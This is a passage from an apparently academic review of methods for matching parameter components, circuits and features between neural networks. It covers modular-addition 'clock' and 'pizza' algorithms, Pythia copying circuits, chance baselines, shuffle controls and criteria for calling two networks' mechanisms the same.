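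Because of that shift, comparing parameter components by the tokens on which they matter could miss matching components. If a component matters on 1,000 scattered tokens in the transformer and its counterpart matters on the token after each of them, the two share almost no tokens, although they do the same job one step apart. Comparing neighbouring positions as well would catch such a pair.

### Two code models

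These feature comparisons often used models from a single developer. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 programming concepts from Python and 57 from Rust.

For each concept, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contain it and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. A second set of prompts contained the keyword outside its usual role, for example in a comment. The concept's score is the share of those neurons that were not active on the second set. If 1,000 neurons are active on every loop prompt and 700 of them are also active on the word "for" in a comment, the score is 0.3.

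The two models ranked the concepts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 means identical order. But the scores peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get their own circuitry, while the model determines where that circuitry is and how it builds up over the layers.

The agreement may partly reflect the keywords rather than the models. Wilam finds that a concept's score depends largely on how ambiguous its keyword is, and both models were given the same keywords in the same prompts. Two networks with different mechanisms could therefore produce similar rankings. The difference in layers also depends on a cut-off. A neuron counts as active if the size of its activation exceeds 0.5, and this cut-off is the same for both models and every layer, although typical activation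 sizes could vary between them. With a cut-off of 0.1, the scores almost vanished. Repeating the comparison with a cut-off scaled to each layer would show how much of the difference is due to the fixed cut-off.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers can examine networks trained on modular addition much more closely, because the task is small enough to work out the whole algorithm. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$, as when adding hours on a clock. Modular addition is a group operation, a type of rule for combining two elements of a set. Other group operations combine rotations or reorderings of objects. Chughtai and others argued in 2023 that networks use one general algorithm for all such operations, but described their evidence for universality as mixed. Later that year, Zhong and others reported that networks learn two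 different algorithms for modular addition alone.

Both begin by placing each number on a circle, at the angle $\theta_a=2\pi fa/n$ for some frequency $f$. The "clock" algorithm then adds the two angles. The "pizza" algorithm adds the two points as vectors. On a 12-hour clock with $f=1$, these pairs all have the answer 6:

| $a$ and $b$ | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,2)$ |
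| 2 and 4 | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,1.73)$ |
| 1 and 5 | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| 0 and 6 | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| 7 and 11 | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,-1)$ |

The clock gives the same point for every pair of inputs $a$ and $b$ with the same sum. The pizza gives different points on one line through the centre, and the network has to recognise the line. The signal is strong when $a$ and $b$ are close together and zero when they are opposite. Zhong and others used this dependence on the distance between the inputs to identify pizzas. They associated clocks with transformers that use ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input, and pizzas with transformers whose attention is fixed to be uniform.

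Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues start from an observation by McCracken and others that neurons in the first layer after the attention step, before their nonlinearity, mostly compute

$$N(a,b)=\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R),$$

where the phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ vary from neuron to neuron. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, we can rewrite this as

$$N(a,b)=(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

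The inputs enter only through the two sums in brackets, which are the coordinates of the pizza's vector sum. However many neurons share the frequency, their joint activity encodes those two numbers and forms a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons encode all four values $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$, and their activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines turns the torus into the disc. Neither case produces the clock's circle in this layer.

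To check which case occurs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded a trained clock network and a trained pizza network from Zhong and others and examined one frequency in each. In both, two directions explained over 99% of the variation among the neurons, as a disc requires. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the inputs on which each neuron responded most strongly. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly where $a=b$. The two attention designs had nearly the same distribution of peaks, 0.03 apart on a scale where 0 means identical. Each was 0.17 to 0.20 away from a design that keeps the two inputs separate and learns the torus.

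The two kinds of transformer still differ in detail. On one of the measures that Zhong and others had used to tell clocks from pizzas, they were 0.78 apart, closer than any other pair of designs. With ordinary attention, some neurons have a second term that depends on the sum $a+b$, which a clock would compute. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this as a minor effect of attention and conclude that all four designs use one class of shapes, the torus and its linear projections.

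Whether two networks match therefore depends on how much detail we keep. Even two discs can look unrelated when we compare neurons. The clock in this test used frequency 21 and the pizza frequency 17, and waves of different frequencies have a correlation of exactly zero over all inputs, so these neurons would not match under the rule of Gurnee and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoid this by relabelling the inputs as $45a$ for the first network and $7a$ for the second, each reduced modulo 59. Both waves then have frequency 1, because $21\times45$ and $17\times7$ both leave a remainder of 1. If we ignore frequency in this way, both networks have the same disc, and if we also ignore the difference between a disc and a torus, all four designs count as one algorithm.

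### Different circuits that do the same job

In language models, researchers have found recurring circuits without such a complete description. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cite work that found consistent circuits for one grammatical task across several sizes of Pythia. Their own experiments show why it is hard to interpret a finding that two circuits look different.

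They gave Pythia models random-looking sequences in which the model has to copy a token from an earlier occurrence, and varied only how common the tokens were. The five conditions were four ranges of token frequency and a control that sampled tokens according to their frequency. An automated method then removed the connections between components that least affected the output. Three runs per condition on each of five models produced 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone don't show that the models process rare tokens separately.

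But the connections found only for one frequency range also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance on their own. Swapping internal activations between frequency ranges didn't hurt performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equally good circuits each time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The tests found two mechanisms in these transformers.

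Many studies score a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search had removed. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so almost any circuit could look complete. The equivalent mistake in parameter decomposition would be to keep a whole weight matrix because one of its pieces belongs to the circuit.

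These comparisons were all between circuits from the same model, so circuits from two networks could differ just as much even if the networks share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues' transfer test needs adapting to compare networks, because a connection from one network can't run in another. A researcher could match the pieces of network A's circuit to pieces of network B, keep only the matched pieces in B, and test whether B still performs the task.

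### Wiring between attention heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared how the parts of a model connect, using only the weights. For a head or neuron that writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$ and a later one that reads through $R$, the strength of the link is

$$C=\frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the length of a matrix when we lay its entries end to end as one vector. The coefficient is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer writes. If we turn either matrix in a random direction, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream.

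Wang mapped the links between heads in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In each model, 70% to 89% of head pairs had links much stronger or weaker than chance would predict, and many were weaker. Before training, only 2% to 3% of pairs were that far from chance. In GPT-2 small, 30 heads formed one community, which included all five known induction heads. Fixing the outputs of these 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text, compared with 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so a comparison limited to them would miss much of the mechanism. Similar ablations worked in six models.

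In a second experiment, Wang removed two directions from each model's residual stream, chosen using the weights and, in the Pythia models, estimates of how the stream encodes position. This reduced copying by 82% to 96% in six models, while removing two random directions reduced it by at most 3%. Wang excluded GPT-Neo-125M because removing two random directions reduced its copying by 60% to 98%, so the experiment could not show whether the chosen directions mattered more than others.

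The control worked in the three Pythia models, but removing the chosen directions damaged more than copying and raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats. Uniform guessing has a total loss of just under 11 nats, so these models had lost most of their ability to predict text. In the three GPT-2 models, the loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats, so they are better evidence for directions that serve copying in particular.

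These findings show the same kind of wiring in several models, but each model has its own communities and its own pair of directions. To claim that the models share a part, one would have to match heads or directions between them, for example by comparing their links.

### From these units to parameter components

The correlation test for neurons would work on the inner activations of parameter components with little change. Random mixtures of one network's read vectors could provide the baseline. The shares of matching neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found would not apply to components. Unlike neurons, components come from a decomposition that varies between runs, which would lower the share that match. Components can also lie along any direction, which could raise it.

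Wang's coefficient carries over even more directly. For two rank-one pieces, it reduces to the absolute value of the cosine between one piece's write vector and the other's read vector, with the same known chance level. In a stream of 768 numbers, a typical chance value is $\sqrt{1/768}\approx0.036$. But in GPT-2 small, Wang counted 140,927 pairs of neurons with a cosine of at least 0.2, where random directions would give 14. Exceeding the chance level is therefore weak evidence of a link between components. Wang compared individual links between heads with other links of the same type and the same distance in layers, and the same could be done for components.

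Modular addition would make a good test of piece-by-piece matching, because we can predict where the matching should fail. The rewritten formula for $N(a,b)$ shows that, for one frequency, the weights from the circle to the neurons form a block with two columns, $\cos\phi$ and $-\sin\phi$. This block has rank two and almost every input needs both columns, so, like the identity matrix, it has no clearly preferred split. Most inputs probably use all the frequencies too, so knowing which tokens each piece matters on would hardly help distinguish one frequency from another. To recognise the disc in two networks, a matching method would have to compare whole blocks and allow for relabelled inputs.

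Evidence about features applies least to parameter components. Similar features show that two networks represent similar things at some point, but different weights could compute the same feature. Wilam's results suggest that networks may be more alike in what they represent than in how they organise it. If so, components from two networks should match better on when they matter than on their layer or their links to other components. One could test this by taking the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, training a second copy from a new seed, decomposing both, and scoring the same pairs of components on all three measures.

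## When can matching give the wrong answer?

A matching procedure returns a best partner for every component, even when the two networks have nothing in common. It can also miss a mechanism that both networks contain. False matches are easier to guard against, because we can construct pairs of networks that share nothing and see how well their components score.

### The best of many candidates

In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and usually lies within about $1/\sqrt d$ of it. The probability that it exceeds some value $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$ or less. If we compare one direction with $N$ random candidates, we should therefore expect up to about $Ne^{-dt^2/2}$ of them to exceed $t$. The best candidate will lie near the value of $t$ at which this number is 1:

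$$Ne^{-dt^2/2}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates and the 768 dimensions of a small model's residual stream, this gives $\sqrt{13.8/768}\approx0.13$. The formula slightly overstates the average, but Bushnaq and colleagues measured similar scores, about 0.13, for untrained write and read vectors. A best match of 0.13 between vectors from two networks is therefore no evidence that the networks share a component. For whole rank-one pieces, the untrained score was 0.012, so a match of 0.13 would be about ten times the chance level.

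Even a million candidates would raise the chance level only to 0.19. The number of dimensions matters more. If 1,000 candidates all lay within the same 100 dimensions, the formula would give 0.37. Activations in real networks vary much more in some directions than in others, and components probably favour those directions, so two unrelated components could score well above 0.13.

Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with this problem when they measured how far two attention heads read from the same part of the residual stream. For their baseline they took a random head, a matrix $W$ with 128 rows and 768 columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix $M=W^\top W$ records which directions the head reads and how strongly. To get the cosine between the matrices of two such heads, we need two averages:

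- $M$ is on average 128 times the identity. Multiplying the matching entries of two independent heads' matrices and adding up the products therefore gives $768\times128^2$ on average.
- Each of the 768 diagonal entries of $M$ has a mean square of $128^2+2\times128$, and each of the $768\times767$ other entries has a mean square of 128. The squared length of $M$ is therefore $768\times128\times897$ on average.

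Dividing the first by the second gives approximately the expected cosine:

$$\frac{768\times128^2}{768\times128\times897}=\frac{128}{897}\approx0.143.$$

A simulation of 1,000 random pairs gave the same value. The value is above zero because the diagonal entries are always positive, so two unrelated heads that each read a little from many directions will overlap.

This derivation treats all 768 directions alike. When Bushnaq and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, they had no formula for the baseline, so they simulated it with random matrices weighted the same way. Weighting can change the baseline a lot. If the activations varied equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the formula would apply to just those 100 and give $128/(100+128+1)\approx0.56$. An overlap of 0.4 would then be below chance, although it is almost three times the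 unweighted baseline. The heads that help attend to the previous token read from subspaces whose weighted overlap is about the same as the simulated baseline, or slightly lower.

### Searching over layers and settings

Comparing more pairs of layers also raises the best score that chance alone can produce. Two four-layer networks have 16 pairs of layers to compare, while two 12-layer networks have 144, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a lucky match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that this effect had distorted comparisons between vision and language models. Several common similarity measures also give wider networks higher scores by chance when the number of inputs stays the same. Both effects made larger models look more alike, regardless of what they had learned.

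Their correction breaks the link between the two networks' inputs. They compared one network's activations on each input with the other's activations on a randomly chosen different input, using the same shuffle in every layer, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then took a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data exceeds at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the observed score:

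$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered one popular similarity measure's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Measures based only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85, so part of the reported convergence remained. In synthetic tests, correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best still gave inflated scores.

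A comparison of components should repeat, on the shuffled data, every choice that depends on the scores, including the layers, clustering settings and type of score. Shuffling whole texts is safer than shuffling single tokens, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. For scores based on weights, we can fit the alignment map to the shuffled texts and use it to match the components.

Testing thousands of components individually also requires a stricter threshold than testing one overall score. With 200 shuffles, the smallest probability we can report is $1/201$, or about 0.5%. Of the 9,972 live components in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 50 would reach that level by chance. One remedy is to record the highest score of any component in each shuffle, and to accept only matches that score higher than nearly all of these maximums.

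### Alignment maps with too much freedom

Even if two networks are unrelated, a general linear map between their streams of 768 numbers can fit any 768 pairs of activations exactly, provided that no activation in the first network is a linear combination of the others. With more pairs the fit is no longer perfect, but a map fitted to $n$ unrelated pairs still appears to explain about $768/n$ of the variance, even though it would explain none on new text. The apparent share is 77% for 1,000 pairs, 8% for 10,000 and less than 1% for 100,000.

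The obvious control is to fit the map on some texts and score the matches on others. Researchers who fit the map to pairs of components instead of activations also need to hold out some components, because a map fitted to 500 pairs of read vectors can send the first vector in each pair exactly to the second, even if the pairs were chosen arbitrarily.

A map can pass this test and still connect directions with different functions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical example in which a neuron added to a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. No later layer uses the neuron, so it doesn't affect the output. Another direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

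Suppose the first coordinate is $-1$ for a singular verb and $+1$ for a plural one, and the second, the useless neuron, is $-2$ for masculine and $+2$ for feminine. "The man" is then $(-1,-2)$ and "the woman" is $(-1,2)$. Replacing the man's position along the diagonal between the two coordinates with the woman's adds $(2,2)$ and produces $(1,0)$, so the model writes "are". The verb changes because the diagonal carries the difference in gender into the coordinate for number, but the result makes it look as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues report that a standard search for such directions finds spurious features of this kind in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

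A map between two networks could be wrong in the same way if it matches a direction that only records gender in one network to a direction that controls verbs in the other. Parameter components give some protection against this. A component that writes only along a direction no later weights use should have no causal importance, so we can leave it out of the matching. But in real networks, few directions are likely to be completely unused, as the added neuron is.

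More flexible maps make false matches much more likely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a non-linear map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. In experiments, such maps passed over 80% of intervention tests on networks with random weights. This is a good reason to match components with a rotation unless a more general map does clearly better on held-out data.

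### Tokens and texts that both networks see

Two components can matter on the same tokens just because those tokens are common. Correlating their on-off records corrects for components that are on nearly everywhere, but a single word can still produce a correlation. We can test for this by shuffling one network's record only among positions that hold the same token.

Suppose the word "is" appears at 5,000 positions. One component in each network matters at 1,000 of them, and both matter at 800 of the same positions. After the shuffle, they would share about $1{,}000\times1{,}000/5{,}000=200$, so the original match depended on the context as well as the word. If each component mattered at every "is", the shuffle would change nothing. The match would then show that both networks respond to the word, but not that they do the same thing with it.

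Inner activations can mislead in a similar way. In the model from the VPD study, the query piece q:308 has a large inner activation on most verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". In the phrase "the challenge is enormous", its inner activation is large, but removing the piece makes no difference. A plain detector for "is" in another network could match q:308 very well on inner activations even though it does a different job. A match should therefore hold for causal importance too.

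A single network can also contain near-duplicates. Two key pieces in the same layer work with q:308. One, k:218, responds to "it", while the other, k:485, responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Bushnaq and colleagues describe their roles as overlapping but slightly specialised. A detector for "it" in another network might match both. We should therefore check whether a component resembles its match in the other network more than it resembles its closest neighbour in its own. If k:218 resembles k:485 as much as it resembles its match, we can claim only that the networks share a family of detectors, not a specific component.

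Shared training text can also produce matches, and whether these count as errors depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that networks trained on similar text develop similar parts, the shared text needs no correction. But two networks may both complete "import numpy as" with "np" only because both memorised the phrase, and a match of this kind is evidence more about the text than about how networks organise themselves. Training the two networks on separate collections of text would show which matches remain. A third network could also be trained on the same text with the words in random order. It would learn how common each word is but no grammar, so matches with its components would show what word frequency alone can produce.

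### Structure that comes from the method

Sparse parameter decomposition describes every network as a set of rank-one pieces, only a few of which are needed at a time. Some resemblance between two networks could therefore come from the method itself. The standard check is to apply the method to untrained networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of trained and randomized networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made the randomized versions by replacing the weights of each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from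 random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

The scores fell close to chance when a token received a new random vector each time it occurred. The structure therefore seems to come at least partly from the text, in which most words are rare. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve this sparseness or even increase it, but they leave the question open. In trained networks, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they continued to respond to one or a few.

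Two networks with different random weights would probably each yield a feature for "Tuesday", and comparing activations would pair them correctly, even though neither network has learned anything. Matches between components that respond to a single token are therefore weak evidence of a learned building block. A random network should be less likely to produce components that depend on context, such as q:308.

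The warning from Shi and colleagues about autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random start also matters here. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) forced each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, these autoencoders explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones and 58% for ones with completely fixed directions.

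If components stay close to their starting values, using the same decomposition seed for two networks could create false matches. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same starting vector, and drift from it independently, have a cosine of about $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ with each other. That is higher than the cosine between VPD's vectors across seeds. The risk is greatest for networks that share coordinates, such as two fine-tuned copies of one model, because their components are compared without an alignment map that would scramble the shared starting values. Using a different decomposition seed for each network removes this risk.

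For parameter components, the random-network control suggested earlier for repeated decompositions also has to cover matching. This requires decomposing two networks with random weights, with the same settings and texts as the trained pair, then running the entire matching procedure on their components. The resulting score would include whatever the method, architecture and text contribute without training.

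The choice of random weights matters. A newly initialised language model often gives every token nearly the same probability, whatever the input. VPD could then remove almost everything without changing the output, leaving few pieces to match. Heap and colleagues used random weights of the same size as a trained model's, which should make the output depend more on the input. Researchers could also keep the trained token vectors and randomise only the rest. This baseline should be harder to beat, since those vectors already place similar words close together.

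### Shared parts that look different

Matching can miss a shared mechanism when one decomposition splits it into several pieces, or when the two decompositions divide a block along different directions. We can measure how often this happens by copying one network's decomposition, merging some pieces and splitting others in the copy, and then matching the copy with the original. We know every component's counterpart, so any counterpart the procedure fails to find is a missed match.

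A deeper network may also spread a job over several layers. Suppose deleting a component from a four-layer network lowers the log probability of "her" by 1.8, and deleting any one of three components from a 12-layer network lowers it by 0.6. If we search the 12-layer network for a single component with a similar effect, we find none. Deleting all three together might lower the log probability by the full 1.8, so the search should include groups of components from different layers.

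Matching can miss a rare mechanism that two networks share if both decompositions leave it out. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, yet explained about 71% of the variance. Decompositions of two networks might likewise agree on common mechanisms and both omit a rare one, though nobody knows whether VPD has the same bias.

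Redundancy causes the most confusing errors. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted for rare and common tokens show how large the apparent differences can be. The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. For the last column, Makou and colleagues took the connections that the search selected for only one frequency range and added them to a core of connections found in all five conditions. They then compared how much accuracy improved on the other ranges with how much it improved on the range the connections were selected for.

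| Model | Overlap, same range searched again | Overlap, different ranges | Benefit on other ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

In the largest model, circuits for different ranges share only 37% of their connections, but the overlap between circuits from repeated searches on the same range is within two percentage points of that figure. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches on a given range, yet each circuit worked equally well on the sequences from the other searches.

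The search removes connections one at a time. If two routes can each do the job, removing either makes little difference, but the other then becomes essential. A tiny change in the input can decide which route survives. Similarly, when two pieces can back each other up, VPD can mark either one as important. Two networks could therefore both contain routes A and B, while VPD marks A as important in one and B in the other.

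Repeating the decomposition helps, but we shouldn't require a component to appear every time. In Pythia-1.4B, connections found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, far less than connections found in most conditions. These experiments treat whole attention heads and MLP layers as units, so they could miss differences inside a head. Parameter components might reveal those differences or add another level of redundancy.

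### A score between chance and ceiling

Raw overlaps are hard to compare because the overlap expected by chance depends on circuit size. If two circuits each contain a share $p$ of a model's connections, picked at random, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$. Circuits in Pythia-1.4B contain 2.8% of the connections, so their expected overlap is 0.014. In the small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained to follow two different rules, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 0.79.

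We can put such results on one scale by measuring how far a score has risen from the chance baseline towards the reproducibility ceiling:

$$s_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}.$$

The normalised score is $(0.366-0.014)/(0.385-0.014)\approx0.95$ for different frequency ranges in Pythia-1.4B and $(0.211-0.141)/(0.789-0.141)\approx0.11$ for the two rules. These scores are consistent with the functional tests, which found that the first pair of circuits does the same job and the second does not, even though the raw overlaps of 0.37 and 0.21 both look low.

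Now take invented data for parameter components from two networks. Unrelated pieces score 0.01, two decompositions of the same network score 0.28, and the two networks score 0.10:

$$s_{\text{norm}}=\frac{0.10-0.01}{0.28-0.01}=\frac{0.09}{0.27}=\frac13.$$

An average score of 0.10 does not show what fraction of components the networks share. They could share a third of them, with those components scoring 0.28 and the rest scoring 0.01. The average is also 0.10 if every component scores 0.10 and none has a convincing match. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the distribution of individual scores.

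A low ceiling also makes weak matches look strong. The observed score of 0.25 in the earlier example would become 0.89 on this scale. The result is sensitive to errors in the ceiling, too. If better measurements lowered the ceiling from 0.28 to 0.19, the original score of 0.10 would rise from about a third of the ceiling to about half without any change in the match.

Gröger and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by measuring against a perfect score instead. With a threshold of 0.02, the same 0.10 becomes $(0.10-0.02)/(1-0.02)\approx0.08$. The same data can correctly be described as a third of what the method can reproduce or as 8% of a perfect match, so a study should publish the three raw numbers along with whichever score it uses.

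## What must a match show before two networks can be said to share a building block?

Even when two components score well above chance and close to the reproducibility ceiling, we may not know what the two networks share. The answer depends on what we mean by "same".

A mechanical watch, a quartz watch and an hourglass share a function, because all three measure time. The two watches also share a method that the hourglass doesn't use, which is to count the beats of something that oscillates at a steady rate. The oscillating part is a balance wheel in the mechanical watch and a crystal in the quartz watch, and the balance wheel would not work in the quartz watch.

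For components of networks, "same" can mean at least four things:

- They have the same input-output role, so they matter on the same inputs and affect the output in the same way.
- They carry out the same algorithm, reaching the result through the same intermediate steps.
- They have the same relations to other parts, so whatever they read from and write to also corresponds.
- They have the same weights up to symmetry, so reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream turns one into the other.

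Suppose two networks each output the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. One computes $a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ and the other computes $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. Each uses one neuron for the ReLU, and both are always right. Deleting that neuron shows the difference:

| Input $(a,b)$ | Either network, intact | $a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ without its neuron | $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ without its neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
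| $(3,5)$ | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| $(5,3)$ | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Both networks return the larger of two numbers, so they have the same input-output role. They arguably use the same algorithm too, since each starts from one number and adds any amount by which the other exceeds it. But they start from different numbers, and no reordering or rescaling of neurons turns one network into the other.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond. They might have the same function, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. In Trott's view, a shared function is the minimum requirement. The other four aren't strictly necessary, but each makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same.

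Trott tested two of these criteria on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at about the same time in all of them, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). Their positions varied more, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Requiring matched components to be in the same layer would therefore reject some good candidates. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the results don't establish that the heads have the same function.

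*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. The method alters parts of each network that have no effect on the task, which produces variants that should still use the same algorithm as the original. If the two networks share an algorithm, the first network's activations should be about as similar to the second's as to those of its own variants. The score is 1 if similarity can't distinguish the two networks and 0 if each network is always more similar to its own variants.

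They tested this on six hand-coded transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries, and each has 100 variants. The four sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So even when we know the algorithms exactly, whether two networks use the same one is a matter of degree.

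On the earlier task of completing sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier reports that the families use different circuits for the task. But the method compares whole sets of activations, so it can't identify which part two networks share.

### How strict should the standard be?

The lenient view is that two networks share a mechanism if each has something that does the same job. Their weights need not be equal, just as a quartz watch doesn't need a balance wheel to count as a watch. Philosophers call this multiple realisability: different physical arrangements can perform the same function. Some have used it to argue that pain can't be a single type of brain state, because animals with very different nervous systems could all feel it. Trott makes a similar comparison with evolutionary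 biology, where different systems often perform the same computation in different ways.

The lenient view is also practical. To predict which of a network's predictions will get worse when it loses information about gender, we may not need to know exactly how its weights encode that information. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a pragmatic position of this kind, in which an explanation only has to let us predict or control the network.

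The best argument for a stricter standard is that a shared function can be trivial. Any two good language models will complete "The princess lost" with "her", so finding this ability in both mostly shows what they learned from their training text. Two mechanisms can also agree on every input we test and disagree on others. And what we learn about one part may not hold for its counterpart. For example, deleting the neuron in $a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ causes errors when $b$ is larger, but deleting its counterpart in the other network causes errors when $a$ is larger.

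Both views face a problem that Méloux and colleagues call identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the accepted tests leave only one candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of over 45,000 explanations.

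They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be. They found 159 placements that passed a standard intervention test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Across further networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

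This is awkward for the strict view, which assumes that each network has one mechanism to compare, and at least as awkward for the lenient view. If thousands of explanations fit each of two networks, some explanation will probably fit both, even if the networks have nothing interesting in common. A shared explanation is therefore evidence of a shared mechanism only if it fits the two networks better than it fits networks that lack the mechanism.

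The numbers may not apply to parameter components, because Méloux and colleagues used toy networks and treated neurons as the units. Their circuit test switches off everything outside the circuit at once, whereas VPD requires that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. VPD's stricter requirement might rule out many of the 45,000 explanations, but no one appears to have counted how many would remain.

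A sensible standard for a shared building block requires more than an equal role but less than equal weights. One network's component should be able to work in place of its counterpart in the other, at the corresponding point in the circuit, on inputs that weren't used to find the match. The two networks that find the larger number fail this standard, and so do the watches, even though the watches use the same method.

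### From a recurring component to a matched circuit

Six tests lead up to this standard, starting with those that take the least work. First, each component should recur in most decompositions of its own network. This test rules out components that appear only because of the decomposition's random seed, but it gives no evidence about the other network. It may also rule out a real mechanism that has a backup.

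The match must then hold on new data and beat the best rival pairing by a clear margin. Suppose component $a$ has an overlap of 0.62 with $b$ and 0.60 with $c$. Another sample of text could easily reverse that order, so we can't say which is the partner. If the overlap with $c$ were only 0.15, and $b$'s best match were also $a$, the pairing would be much clearer. These checks guard against chance matches and near-duplicates within the same network, but the fur and dog detectors from the earlier example could still pass them.

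Removing either matched component should change the same behaviour by a similar amount. Cosine similarity alone can't show this, because it ignores size. Suppose deleting $a$ lowers the log probability of "her" by 2.0 and raises that of "his" by 0.6, while deleting $b$ changes them by $-0.2$ and $+0.06$. The cosine is 1, but $b$ has only a tenth of the effect. We should also compare the sizes of the changes, and repeat the comparison with each component only partly removed, because two components might have equal effects when fully deleted but very different effects at half strength.

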